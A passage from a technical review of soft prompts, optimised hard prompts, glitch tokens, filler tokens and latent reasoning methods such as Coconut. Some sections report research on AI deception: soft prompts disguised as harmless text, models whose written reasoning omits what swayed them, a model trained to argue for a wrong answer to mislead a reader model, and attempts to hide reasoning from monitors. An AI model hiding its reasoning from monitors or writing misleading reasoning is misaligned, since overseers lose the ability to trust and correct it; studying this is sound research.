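Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this method can fail in a real model. They set out to train soft prompts that do one task well while their nearest tokens spell out a text of the researchers' choosing. To the usual loss $\mathcal{L}(P)$ they added a penalty for moving away from that text's embeddings $E(t)$:

$$\mathcal{L}'(P) = \mathcal{L}(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\|P - E(t)\|^2}{k}$$

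Here $k$ is the number of vectors, and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the penalty. Training started from the chosen text itself. They used GPT-2 Large and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The table gives averages over all of them:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, with penalty | Overlap of nearest tokens with the chosen text |
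|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer to a question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94 per cent typically means that one word is wrong. A prompt could therefore classify film reviews almost as well as an ordinary soft prompt while its nearest tokens spelled out an instruction for an entirely different task. Larger models and longer prompts made this easier. When the prompt had only four vectors, the overlap fell below 60 per cent.

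Khashabi and colleagues' result proves that a soft prompt's nearest tokens can't be trusted without a separate check, and that a harmful soft prompt could look like harmless text. They searched deliberately for prompts with misleading nearest tokens, so those of an ordinary soft prompt may still be accurate. The text they chose had nothing to do with the task, and using a stronger penalty to pull the vectors closer to it led to poor accuracy. Nearly all of the effect must therefore come from the small differences between the vectors and the token embeddings, which nearest-token projection discards.

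### Swapping in the nearest tokens

One such check is to replace the soft prompt with the nearest tokens and run the task again. Patel and colleagues report that this removes the entire performance gain. They give two possible reasons: token embeddings are so sparse that the nearest one is usually far away, and the model may behave erratically between them.

Their own soft prompts are weak evidence on this point. On BoolQ, a small T5 model scored 62 per cent with the best soft prompt and 38 per cent with no prompt. These figures add up to 100, as they would if the model always gave one answer with the prompt and the other without it. In that case, the model had little skill at the task to lose.

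*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, reports the opposite result. The researchers used soft prompts of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. With ten labelled pictures per subject area, the average score rose from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100, matching the best LoRA they tried. When they replaced each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch, the model kept most of the improvement.

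This is hard to reconcile with another of their findings. They started training from the embedding of a single space, because a space leaves the prompt's meaning unchanged, and the nearest text tokens stayed close to that starting point. It isn't obvious how tokens so close to a space could account for most of the gain. The image patches may have contributed more of it.

In a variant, the researchers left the object's name out of the question, so the soft prompt had to supply it. The nearest image patches then showed the object, while the nearest text tokens stayed near the space. Someone who looked only at the vocabulary would have concluded that the vectors had learned almost nothing. When the question included the name, the vectors did not match patches of the object, probably because the question already identified it.

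### Descriptions from the model's own processing

Nearest-token projection uses the input vectors before the model has processed them. InSPEcT, the method introduced in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024), instead applies Patchscopes to the hidden states that a soft prompt produces. It inserts these hidden states into another prompt, at placeholders that follow descriptions of other classification tasks and their possible answers.

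The researchers trained soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For film reviews, one description of a soft prompt was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". For news articles, the model listed the four classes, which were sports, technology, business and world. Soft prompts that performed better tended to have more accurate descriptions, and longer prompts gave better descriptions.

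It is less clear how much of the task these descriptions capture. A soft prompt for film reviews has to make the model answer "positive" or "negative". Even if its hidden states only made those two words likely, the model could still guess the rest of the description, especially after reading several other descriptions in the same format.

In a second experiment, which went beyond the names of the answers, Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Certain words in SNLI tend to appear with certain answers, so a model can learn to use them as shortcuts. When the researchers asked which features the task relied on, such words came up more often than with untrained prompts. The model also tended to overuse the answer associated with a word that came up, but on average showed no such bias for words that didn't.

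They haven't shown that the descriptions identify what makes the prompts work. They acknowledge that this would require changing a description, turning it back into a soft prompt and checking whether performance changes to match. The descriptions also can't reliably replace the soft prompts, because they don't always get the model to answer with the right labels.

A single description may not be enough for more complicated behaviour. In *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, another project page from the same site, a model gave many descriptions of a soft prompt for a writing style. The descriptions named both real and invented authors, and none captured the whole effect.

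### The price of readable prompts

Another approach is to look for a prompt that is readable from the start. Patel and colleagues required that the words have the same effect as the prompt they stand for, and that people be able to understand them. A prompt made of real tokens meets the first requirement automatically. For the second, they rewarded low perplexity, meaning text to which GPT-2 XL assigns high probability.

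There was a trade-off between accuracy and predictability. When only accuracy counted, the best five-token prompt for classifying film reviews with a small version of GPT-2 was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which scored 81 per cent. A slight reward for predictability led to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which scored 71 per cent. When only predictability counted, the result was "Site Style Set Style :", which scored 50 per cent, no better than chance.

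Patel and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but none of these prompts is readable. The more predictable ones repeat common words, and one fifteen-token prompt consisted mostly of "Info". The experiment is better evidence that perplexity is a poor measure of readability than that clear prompts must perform worse. A larger model that has learned to follow instructions might well do better with a plain question than with any of these prompts.

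### Turning a soft prompt into an instruction

The Carnegie Mellon and Apple researchers tried to convert their soft prompts into ordinary instructions. When they asked the model what a soft prompt meant, it usually named the nearest text token, which was the space character. So they kept the soft prompt in its usual place and had the model describe the objects in each training picture. The model then condensed these descriptions into one instruction, which the researchers tested without the soft prompt.

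| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Instruction written without the soft prompt's help | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the soft prompt's help | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

The last figure is higher than the 14.2 above because it uses the better of two placements for each dataset, chosen with the test data.

The instruction recovers nearly half of the soft prompt's gain, but almost all of that comes from describing and summarising the pictures, which the model could do without the soft prompt. The remaining 0.3 points are an average across twenty datasets. The soft prompt improved the instruction by an average of 1.9 points for ten of them and made it worse by 1.4 for the other ten. It helped most with aerial pictures, where it added 4.1 points. These are single runs, and scores varied by 20 to 28 per cent when the researchers repeated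 the training, so an average difference of 0.3 is little evidence that the soft prompt improves the instruction.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also compares the vectors and the written instructions in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Although the vectors came from a different model, they did better than the instructions on 18 of the 20 datasets, by 2.3 points on average. The vectors must contain something useful that the instructions left out, and it isn't entirely specific to the model they came from. Better instructions might have captured it, so the result doesn't show that it can't be put into words.

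### Why distance is a poor guide

Vectors that are close together in embedding space can affect a model very differently, although nearest-token projection assumes they do similar things. A small step in the input changes the output by roughly the step multiplied by the Jacobian for that text, so the effect depends on the step's direction as well as its length. The output may hardly change after a long step in one direction, such as lengthening a vector that the next layer rescales anyway, but change a lot after a short step in another. Gradient descent moves a soft prompt mostly in the directions that affect the loss most, so a trained prompt can get most of its effect from steps that barely change its distance to any token.

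Even this approximation fails for larger steps, as the mixtures of countries show. If the threshold for a pair is at $\alpha = 0.5$, moving $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 may change very little in the middle layers, while moving it from 0.49 to 0.51, a step one tenth as long, can replace one country with the other. The threshold also varies from sentence to sentence, so no fixed distance in embedding space could predict which country the model will represent.

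## Finding word prompts with gradients from embedding space

A soft prompt is hard to reuse with other models because their vectors may have a different length or different coordinates, and most commercial chatbots accept only text. A hard prompt consists of actual tokens, so it avoids both problems, and people can at least inspect it.

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token prompts, far too many to find the best hard prompt by trying them all. Rounding a trained soft prompt to its nearest tokens often loses much of the benefit, because training never tests the rounded prompt. It works better to include real tokens in the search from the start and use gradients to choose among them.

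### Estimating the effect of a swap

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) tested which facts they could get from BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. To get birthplaces, for example, they gave it a person's name, a few adjustable tokens and a blank. They then looked for tokens that made BERT fill in the right place for as many people as possible.

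AutoPrompt changes one adjustable token at a time. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the current token's embedding, $e_w$ the embedding of a candidate $w$, and $g$ the gradient of the right answer's log probability with respect to the input vector at that position. Swapping in $w$ should then change the log probability by about

$$\Delta_w \approx (e_w - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g .$$

A single backward pass gives $g$, and one dot product per token then scores the whole vocabulary.

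Suppose the prompt is "Obama of ___", the right answer is "Hawaii", and "of" is the token we can adjust. In this invented example, "of" has the embedding (1, 0), the gradient is (−0.5, 1), and "Hawaii" starts with a probability of 2 per cent.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| grew | (−1, 0.8) | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| born | (0, 1) | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| owns | (0.5, −1) | −0.75 | Not tested |

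AutoPrompt then runs the model on the most promising candidates, "grew" and "born". "Grew" has the better estimate, but it raises the probability of "Hawaii" only to about 4 per cent. "Born" raises it to 13 per cent, so AutoPrompt puts "born" into the prompt. This check is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of small steps, and tokens are far apart. The real method averages over many facts and tests the candidates on facts that weren't used to compute the gradient.

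Across 41 kinds of fact, BERT's top prediction was right 43.3 per cent of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts and 31.1 per cent with handwritten ones. Most of AutoPrompt's prompts make little sense. For the position a sportsperson plays in, BERT was right 0.5 per cent of the time with the handwritten prompt "[name] plays in ___ position" and 41.7 per cent with AutoPrompt's "[name] played colors skier ↔ defensive ___".

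The handwritten prompt in that example is awkward English, so it was easy to beat. When the task was to name the country or region a city is the capital of, the handwritten prompt scored 74 per cent and the one found by the search scored 40. Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and correct answers out of the prompts so that a prompt couldn't contain the answer. But they note that when one answer is much more common than the others, the search often just makes that answer more likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring common answers rather than from retrieving facts already stored in BERT.

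### Keeping a continuous copy

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, stay closer to soft prompts. Their method, called PEZ, keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt and works as follows:

1. Start each vector at the embedding of a randomly chosen token.
2. Find the token embedding nearest to each vector.
3. Run the model on those tokens and compute the gradient of the loss there.
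4. Apply the gradient to the continuous vectors, not to the tokens.
5. Repeat, and return the nearest tokens at the end.

The toy model's embeddings show why the fourth step matters. Suppose the vector starts at "the", (1, 0), the gradient there is (1, −1) and the step size is 0.1. The first step moves the vector to (0.9, 0.1), which is still nearest to "the", so the gradient stays the same. After six steps the vector is at (0.4, 0.6) and the nearest token is "cat". A method that rounded the vector itself after every step would keep returning to (1, 0) and never reach "cat". Wen and colleagues report that earlier methods stall in this way unless the step size is carefully tuned.

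In their main experiments, Wen and colleagues recovered a text prompt from a picture. They used CLIP, a model that turns texts and pictures into vectors and gives matching pairs similar vectors. PEZ searched for eight tokens whose vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the picture's. Wen and colleagues then gave those tokens to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared the new pictures with the originals using a larger CLIP model that was not used in the search.

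| Prompt | Length | Similarity, varied web images | Similarity, celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 tokens | 0.697 | 0.602 |
| CLIP Interrogator | About 77 tokens | 0.707 | 0.558 |
| CLIP Interrogator, shortened | 8 tokens | 0.539 | 0.360 |
| Soft prompt | 8 vectors | 0.408 | 0.451 |

CLIP Interrogator is a tool that combines a captioning model with a bank of over 100,000 phrases. PEZ came close to it on web images and beat it on portraits, using about a tenth as many tokens. PEZ's prompts mix real words with fragments and emojis. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the tokens included "milkyway" and "campfire". Joining the prompts for two pictures, one of painted horses on a beach and one of a sunset in a forest, produced images that combined the two scenes.

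The soft prompt did much worse than PEZ, although it had more freedom and Stable Diffusion uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the search. It probably exploited features that raise CLIP's score but don't help generate the picture, and restricting PEZ to real tokens ruled out many of these. Similarly, longer hard prompts kept improving CLIP's score, but the pictures were best at around 16 tokens.

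In a language model, the extra freedom of soft prompts helped. Wen and colleagues searched for prompts that make GPT-2 Large classify film reviews. The model got 81 per cent right with a fixed template alone, 88 per cent with PEZ's tokens added and 93 per cent with a soft prompt. The soft prompt's five-point lead counts against the input claim only if no better hard prompt exists, and this kind of search can easily miss one. The hard prompts also worked in other models. They raised accuracy from 59 to 72 per cent in OPT-6.7B, a Meta model about nine times as large as GPT-2 Large.

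### Unreadable prompts that mimic readable ones

Instead of looking for a prompt that does a task well, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for one that imitates another prompt. They took 100 ordinary instructions and had the chat model Vicuna-7B produce 100 outputs $d_1, \dots, d_{100}$ for each. They then searched for a prompt $p$ that makes the same outputs as likely as possible, and measured its distance from the original prompt $p^*$ by

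$$\hat d(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\Big].$$

This is an estimate of the KL divergence. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search needs only the outputs, not the original prompt. The search swaps tokens much as AutoPrompt does. The most successful version started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

For the instruction "Describe the star formation process.", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was at 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical output is about 80 times less likely under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's. Melamed and colleagues call the garbled prompts evil twins. The twins were closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses for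 92 per cent of the instructions, but for only about half when the search started from arbitrary tokens.

These distances make GPT-4's guesses look worse than they are, because they are based on how well a prompt reproduces the exact outputs, and a good paraphrase can lead to an equally good answer in different words. The twins also often keep the most informative words of the original. "Name two ways to aerate soil." became "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", and a person could guess the topic from that.

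The leftover words may also explain why the twins work in other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins from Vicuna-7B to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself, and had GPT-4 judge whether each response answered the original instruction:

| Model | Twins with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B (source of the twins) | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 |

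Every model except Claude 3 Haiku gave top-rated answers to more than half of the twins. Gemini Pro did slightly better than the model they were made for, perhaps because it was better at guessing the instruction from the words that remained.

But the other tokens also affect the output. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing one of the first six tokens with a marker for an unknown token generally changed the outputs more for a twin than for the original. Shuffling the tokens nearly always disturbed the originals more than the twins in the Pythia models, but usually disturbed the twins more in Mistral-7B. The researchers also tried to make the twins more readable by penalising improbable text or allowing only common English tokens. This removed some of the strange characters, but the twins didn't match the originals any better.

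### What optimised prompts consist of

Three of the same researchers (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) later studied which parts of such prompts matter, in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They made twins for 17 open models and for a small model they had trained on children's stories. The small model's vocabulary consisted of whole words, so its twins contained no word fragments. The twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "glanced dancers."

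They removed one token at a time and measured how much the outputs changed. In the twin about the bee, removing the final full stop scored 16.2, and removing "Bee", the next most important token, scored 2.8. Other twins also had one very influential token and many that hardly mattered. In both the twins and the original prompts, the most influential token was often a punctuation mark, and nouns were the most common kind of token overall. Punctuation probably matters so much because it tends to come last, at the position from which the model predicts the next token.

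This seems to conflict with the finding in *Prompts have evil twins* that the odd tokens matter, but the two tests differ. This one removed tokens, whereas the earlier one replaced them with an unfamiliar marker, which may itself have disrupted the model. A twin can also be more fragile than an ordinary sentence and still depend mostly on one token.

Optimised prompts contain more rare tokens than ordinary text does. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the search picks these tokens more often because models react strongly to tokens that seldom appeared in training. A simpler possible explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores how common a token is will mostly land on rare ones.

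The researchers then used linear probes on a few coordinates of the hidden state at the last token. These probes distinguished twins from ordinary text with high accuracy. Similar probes were close to chance at distinguishing ordinary prompts from randomly generated ones, a surprising result which suggests that the first probes were detecting more than gibberish. Setting the most informative coordinates to zero mostly did about as much damage to ordinary prompts as to twins, so there is little sign that twins rely on a separate mechanism.

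They also used the logit lens to compare each twin with its original at every layer. In chat models, the two readings were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. The agreement at the end is expected because the search selects twins for similar outputs. The early agreement may not mean much either, since early readings from this lens are often uninformative. But the gap in the middle suggests that the model doesn't simply repair the garbled text and then process it as if it were the original.

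Unreadable prompts show that a sequence of tokens can affect a model in ways that don't depend on what it means to people. A strange combination of token embeddings can shift the output in the same direction as a clear sentence. Attackers use similar searches to find text that makes a model misbehave. The newest models in the 2025 study were small Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with at most about 3 billion weights, so the results may not hold for today's largest models.

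### Tokens that the model never learned

Researchers discovered the effects of some rare tokens by accident. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were developing a method, described in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, for generating prompts that lead to a chosen completion. They clustered the token embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an open model with the same tokens. Most clusters contained related words, but the tokens closest to their centres were often strings like "SolidGoldMagikarp", "attRot" and "EStreamFrame".

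Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, report that in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 these were the tokens nearest to the centre of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, the embedding of "SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centre, while the average distance is 1.003. They showed the models three examples of repeating a string and then asked for a fourth:

| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words | Nonsense strings |
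|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions gave stranger answers. When they asked it to repeat "GoldMagikarp", it once replied "You said 'slaught'".

The models could repeat random letters and digits well, so the oddness of the strings doesn't explain why they failed to repeat them. Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the tokens to the usernames of people on a Reddit forum where users count upwards, one number per comment. These names probably appeared often enough in the text used to build the tokeniser to get their own tokens, but rarely or never in the text used to train the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo report that various other models also have such undertrained tokens.

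If a token never appears in the input during training, its embedding has little chance to acquire a useful value. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that most of these embeddings stayed close to their random starting points. They think different starting values could explain why the anomalous tokens in GPT-2 XL are among the furthest from the centre instead of the nearest. One commenter pointed out that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so training also moves the vectors of tokens that never appear, to stop the model from predicting them. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small also uses one matrix for both, and its anomalous tokens ended up near the centre.

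These tokens complicate the argument that vectors matching no token must be meaningless to a model. The models could hardly use the embedding of "SolidGoldMagikarp", even though it belongs to a token. Gurnee and colleagues' mixtures of two countries match no token, but they still led to a recognisable country in the middle layers. Whether a model can use a vector seems to depend on what the model learned to do with similar vectors, and whether the vector matches a token is only a rough guide to that.

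## Reasoning in written tokens and reasoning in vectors

People made the input vectors described so far by training them, mixing them or computing them from pictures. A model can also produce vectors and take them back in as input instead of writing out its reasoning. To judge what such a model gains or loses, we need to know what written reasoning does. The trace claim is that the written tokens contain the reasoning that determines the answer.

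### What a written step adds

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" A model that answers immediately has to find both the director and the year in one pass through its layers. Suppose it has 40 layers and looks up birth years in layers 15 to 20, but doesn't identify Spielberg until layer 25. The name is then available too late for the lookup. If the model writes "Steven Spielberg" first, the name becomes part of the input to the next pass, where all 40 layers can use it.

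This seems to happen in real models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models retrieved the intermediate fact but their higher layers often didn't use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Biran and colleagues (2024) corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers by copying a late hidden state back into an earlier layer. A second pass can therefore help even if the model writes nothing.

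Writing a result down also makes it definite. A hidden state may favour "Spielberg" only slightly, but once the program has sampled the name, its usual embeddings are fed back in, and the model has processed those many times in training.

Written text may also make information in the prompt easier to use. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B captions of pictures and had it write 128 tokens imagining each scene. They checked whether captions of similar pictures led to similar hidden states, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Hidden states averaged over the generated tokens scored 0.410, and those at the prompt scored 0.184, although the prompt already contained the whole caption. The score measures how the hidden states are arranged, and the model's answers may not improve with it.

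### Answers without written steps

Detkov and colleagues tested how many facts a model can combine when it has to answer immediately. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. In one condition, the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with sixteen decoy chains. In another, the model had to rely on memory, and the researchers used only chains whose facts it could recall individually.

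When the facts were in the prompt, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right at least 94 per cent of the time with up to three facts. Accuracy fell quickly with more facts, and Kimi, the best of the three, got 81 per cent right with four and 29 per cent with six. When the models had to remember the facts, they got only 37 to 64 per cent right with two and at most 12 per cent with four. The gap may be because a model can start to connect facts in the prompt while it reads them. The study covers only models with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't measure how much writing out their reasoning would have helped.

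The ability to combine even two facts seems to develop late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second three was born. No model reliably did better than guessing randomly among the three years.

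Some recent models can work out much more without writing intermediate steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and told them to answer immediately. Qwen3-235B got 11 per cent right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46 and GPT-5.5 got 99.8. The researchers don't treat these figures as a ranking, because they couldn't control how each company runs its model.

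GPT-5.5's answers to these problems have no written trace, so the trace claim can't be true of everything a model works out. Its defenders can limit it to problems that a model solves only by writing. For those problems, they have a simple argument:

1. Models answer many questions better when they write out steps first.
2. Writing steps could help only if the reasoning took place in them.
3. So the reasoning takes place in the written steps.

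The second premise does not account for the fact that every written token also adds a position, with its own vector at every layer. These extra vectors might help the model regardless of what the tokens say.

### Dots instead of steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this possibility by replacing the steps with a row of dots. These filler tokens are the same for every question, so they can't spell out any reasoning. The main task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

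The researchers trained small four-layer transformers with 34 million weights. On lists of twelve items, a model that had to answer at once was right 66 per cent of the time, close to chance, even after five times as much training. With dots before the answer, accuracy was 100 per cent. On an easier task with pairs, the best scores were 79 per cent without intermediate tokens, 94 per cent with filler and 95 per cent with written steps.

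Pfau and colleagues suggest that each dot's position could add up one pair of items in one layer, and the next layer could check whether a third item completes the sum. They tested whether the dots hold useful results by freezing all but the last attention layer of the trained model and retraining that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with 60 per cent of the dots.

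However, dots can't replace every kind of written step. Since the dots are known in advance, a model can process them all at once. More dots allow more calculations side by side, but the number of layers still limits how many calculations can build on one another in sequence. Written steps remove this limit because each new token depends on the result of a full pass through the layers. In theory, enough written steps let a transformer solve problems that no practical number of dots would, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

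The small models also learned to use dots only when half of their training examples showed the sums of all the pairs, written out in a fixed order. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. In nearly every run, the same was true of models trained on more natural steps, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Filler tokens in recent models

Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which filler tokens didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. Several newer models do benefit, without special training. Brauer and colleagues placed dots, counting numbers or the alphabet between a question and its answer. These are some of their results for two large open models:

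| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a remembered one | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two remembered numbers | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Give the last letter of a remembered name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. This makes sense if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, since a position can draw only on earlier ones.

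The logit lens shows some of this work. In one task, DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements. The first atomic number was most readable at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model gave a wrong answer, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. A Jacobian lens gave almost the same readings.

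To test whether the answer depends on these hidden states, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts. They copied what attention had stored at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run, the answer to the first question then rose from 96th to 11th place on average, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. The dots therefore hold information specific to the question, though the model doesn't rely on them alone.

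They also compared filler with written steps on the chains of equations. With filler dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This suggests that filler gives a single pass more positions to compute in and doesn't imitate step-by-step reasoning, although the comparison covers only one task and one model.

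Baherwani and colleagues found less consistent gains. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46 to 57 per cent on nested arithmetic and from 72 to 82 per cent on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 improved only on multiplication, and GLM-5 improved on neither. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models, but using more than 64 padding tokens severely harmed most models' performance.

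Some of these gains don't come from hidden reasoning. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from using any earlier text, Qwen3-235B still improved at multiplication in a test without worked examples. The model can't have used those positions to work on the question, and the filler may have helped by changing how the model divided attention.

These experiments refute the second premise of the argument, because extra positions can help even when they contain no steps. But Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped much less than written steps on the same problems, so the content of the steps must matter too. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the J-space, Claude lost much less accuracy on school mathematics if it could write its steps down, which also suggests that their content matters.

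### Whether the written steps fix the answer

Even when written steps help a model, they may leave out something that determines its answer. Brauer and colleagues review several studies of such omissions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased examples in a prompt could sway a model's answer, and that the model could then write plausible reasoning that didn't mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints into prompts for models trained to reason at length. When the models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time in some settings and much more often in others.

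Written reasoning can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that they could decode a model's final answer from its hidden states much earlier than a monitor could identify it from the text. Some of the later steps may therefore play no part in reaching the answer, but early decoding doesn't prove this, because those steps could still have changed the answer.

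Baherwani and colleagues produced a more extreme case by rewarding Qwen3-235B for solving school mathematics problems, but reducing the reward if another model could get the right answer from the same written reasoning. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and then argue for a wrong answer. Its final answer was still right, while the other model followed the argument and got the problem wrong. The text contained the right answer, but the argument at the end did not determine the trained model's final answer.

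Other results support the trace claim. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025) showing that a model with 1.5 billion weights uses the intermediate results it writes. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to write about one question while hiding its reasoning about a second question in that text. The model never did this and earned the reward in other ways. In one version, replacing the text about the first question with a single random token made no difference to the model's answers to the second.

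Emmons and colleagues argue that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they can't solve a task without writing. This seems to be the best case for the trace claim, because a long chain of dependent results has to pass through the written tokens at some point. However, models differ in how much they can do without writing. GPT-5.5 easily does nested arithmetic that Qwen3-235B mostly can't do without writing, so the same written steps could be necessary for Qwen3-235B but not for GPT-5.5.

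### Feeding the final vector back

If the benefit of a written step comes partly from the additional pass, a model might not need the word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". While the model reasons, the program doesn't draw a token. It takes the final hidden state at the last position and uses it as the next input vector:

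$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1},\; \dots$$

Here $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of the last token before the reasoning starts, and $h_i$ is the final hidden state at that token's position. Special markers indicate where the continuous thoughts begin and end. The model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

In the toy model, the final vector after "the cat" is (1, 2). Normally the program draws "sat", so the third position starts from (−1, −1), and the most likely next token is "cat", at 77 per cent. If the third position starts from (1, 2) instead, the most likely next token is "sat", at 97 per cent. Feeding the vector back therefore doesn't have the same effect as feeding in the word "sat". A real model also has to learn how to use such vectors.

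Hao and colleagues teach it gradually, using problems with written solutions. For a solution with three steps and one continuous thought per step, the stages are:

1. Train on the question, all three written steps and the answer.
2. Replace the first written step with a continuous thought.
3. Replace the first two steps with two thoughts.
4. Replace all three steps, so that only the thoughts separate the question from the answer.

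The loss counts only the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it makes the rest of the solution more likely. Gradient descent can adjust the whole chain because feeding back a vector, unlike sampling a token, doesn't interrupt the gradient. But training is slow because the model has to compute the thoughts one after another.

The researchers tested Coconut on GPT-2 with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that the model solves by finding a path of up to six steps through a network of related concepts. A version of GPT-2 trained to write its steps often invented relations or followed a path to the wrong concept. Coconut made fewer of these mistakes, and its accuracy rose as it used more continuous thoughts. Continuous thoughts also improved accuracy on school mathematics, but the researchers claim an advantage over written steps only for logic puzzles.

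"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" attributes the advantage to a continuous thought's ability to keep several possible next steps open while the model rules out the bad ones. Writing down one step commits the model to it. To check this explanation, the researchers made the model switch to writing after a few thoughts and examined how it continued. Every final hidden state contains scores for several next tokens, so the presence of alternatives is not new, but Coconut also carries them into the next pass.

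GPT-2 is a small model, and the puzzles were designed to require search. The method may be hard to scale up. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, point out that models with more than 7 billion weights typically use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so their final hidden states don't match their input embeddings. According to the paper, even extensive retraining has trouble making them match. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used Coconut and a related method, CODI, with models of up to 4 billion weights.

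### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Soft Thinking, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids this mismatch and needs no training. At each step of reasoning, the program feeds back an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities $p_k$ that the model has just computed:

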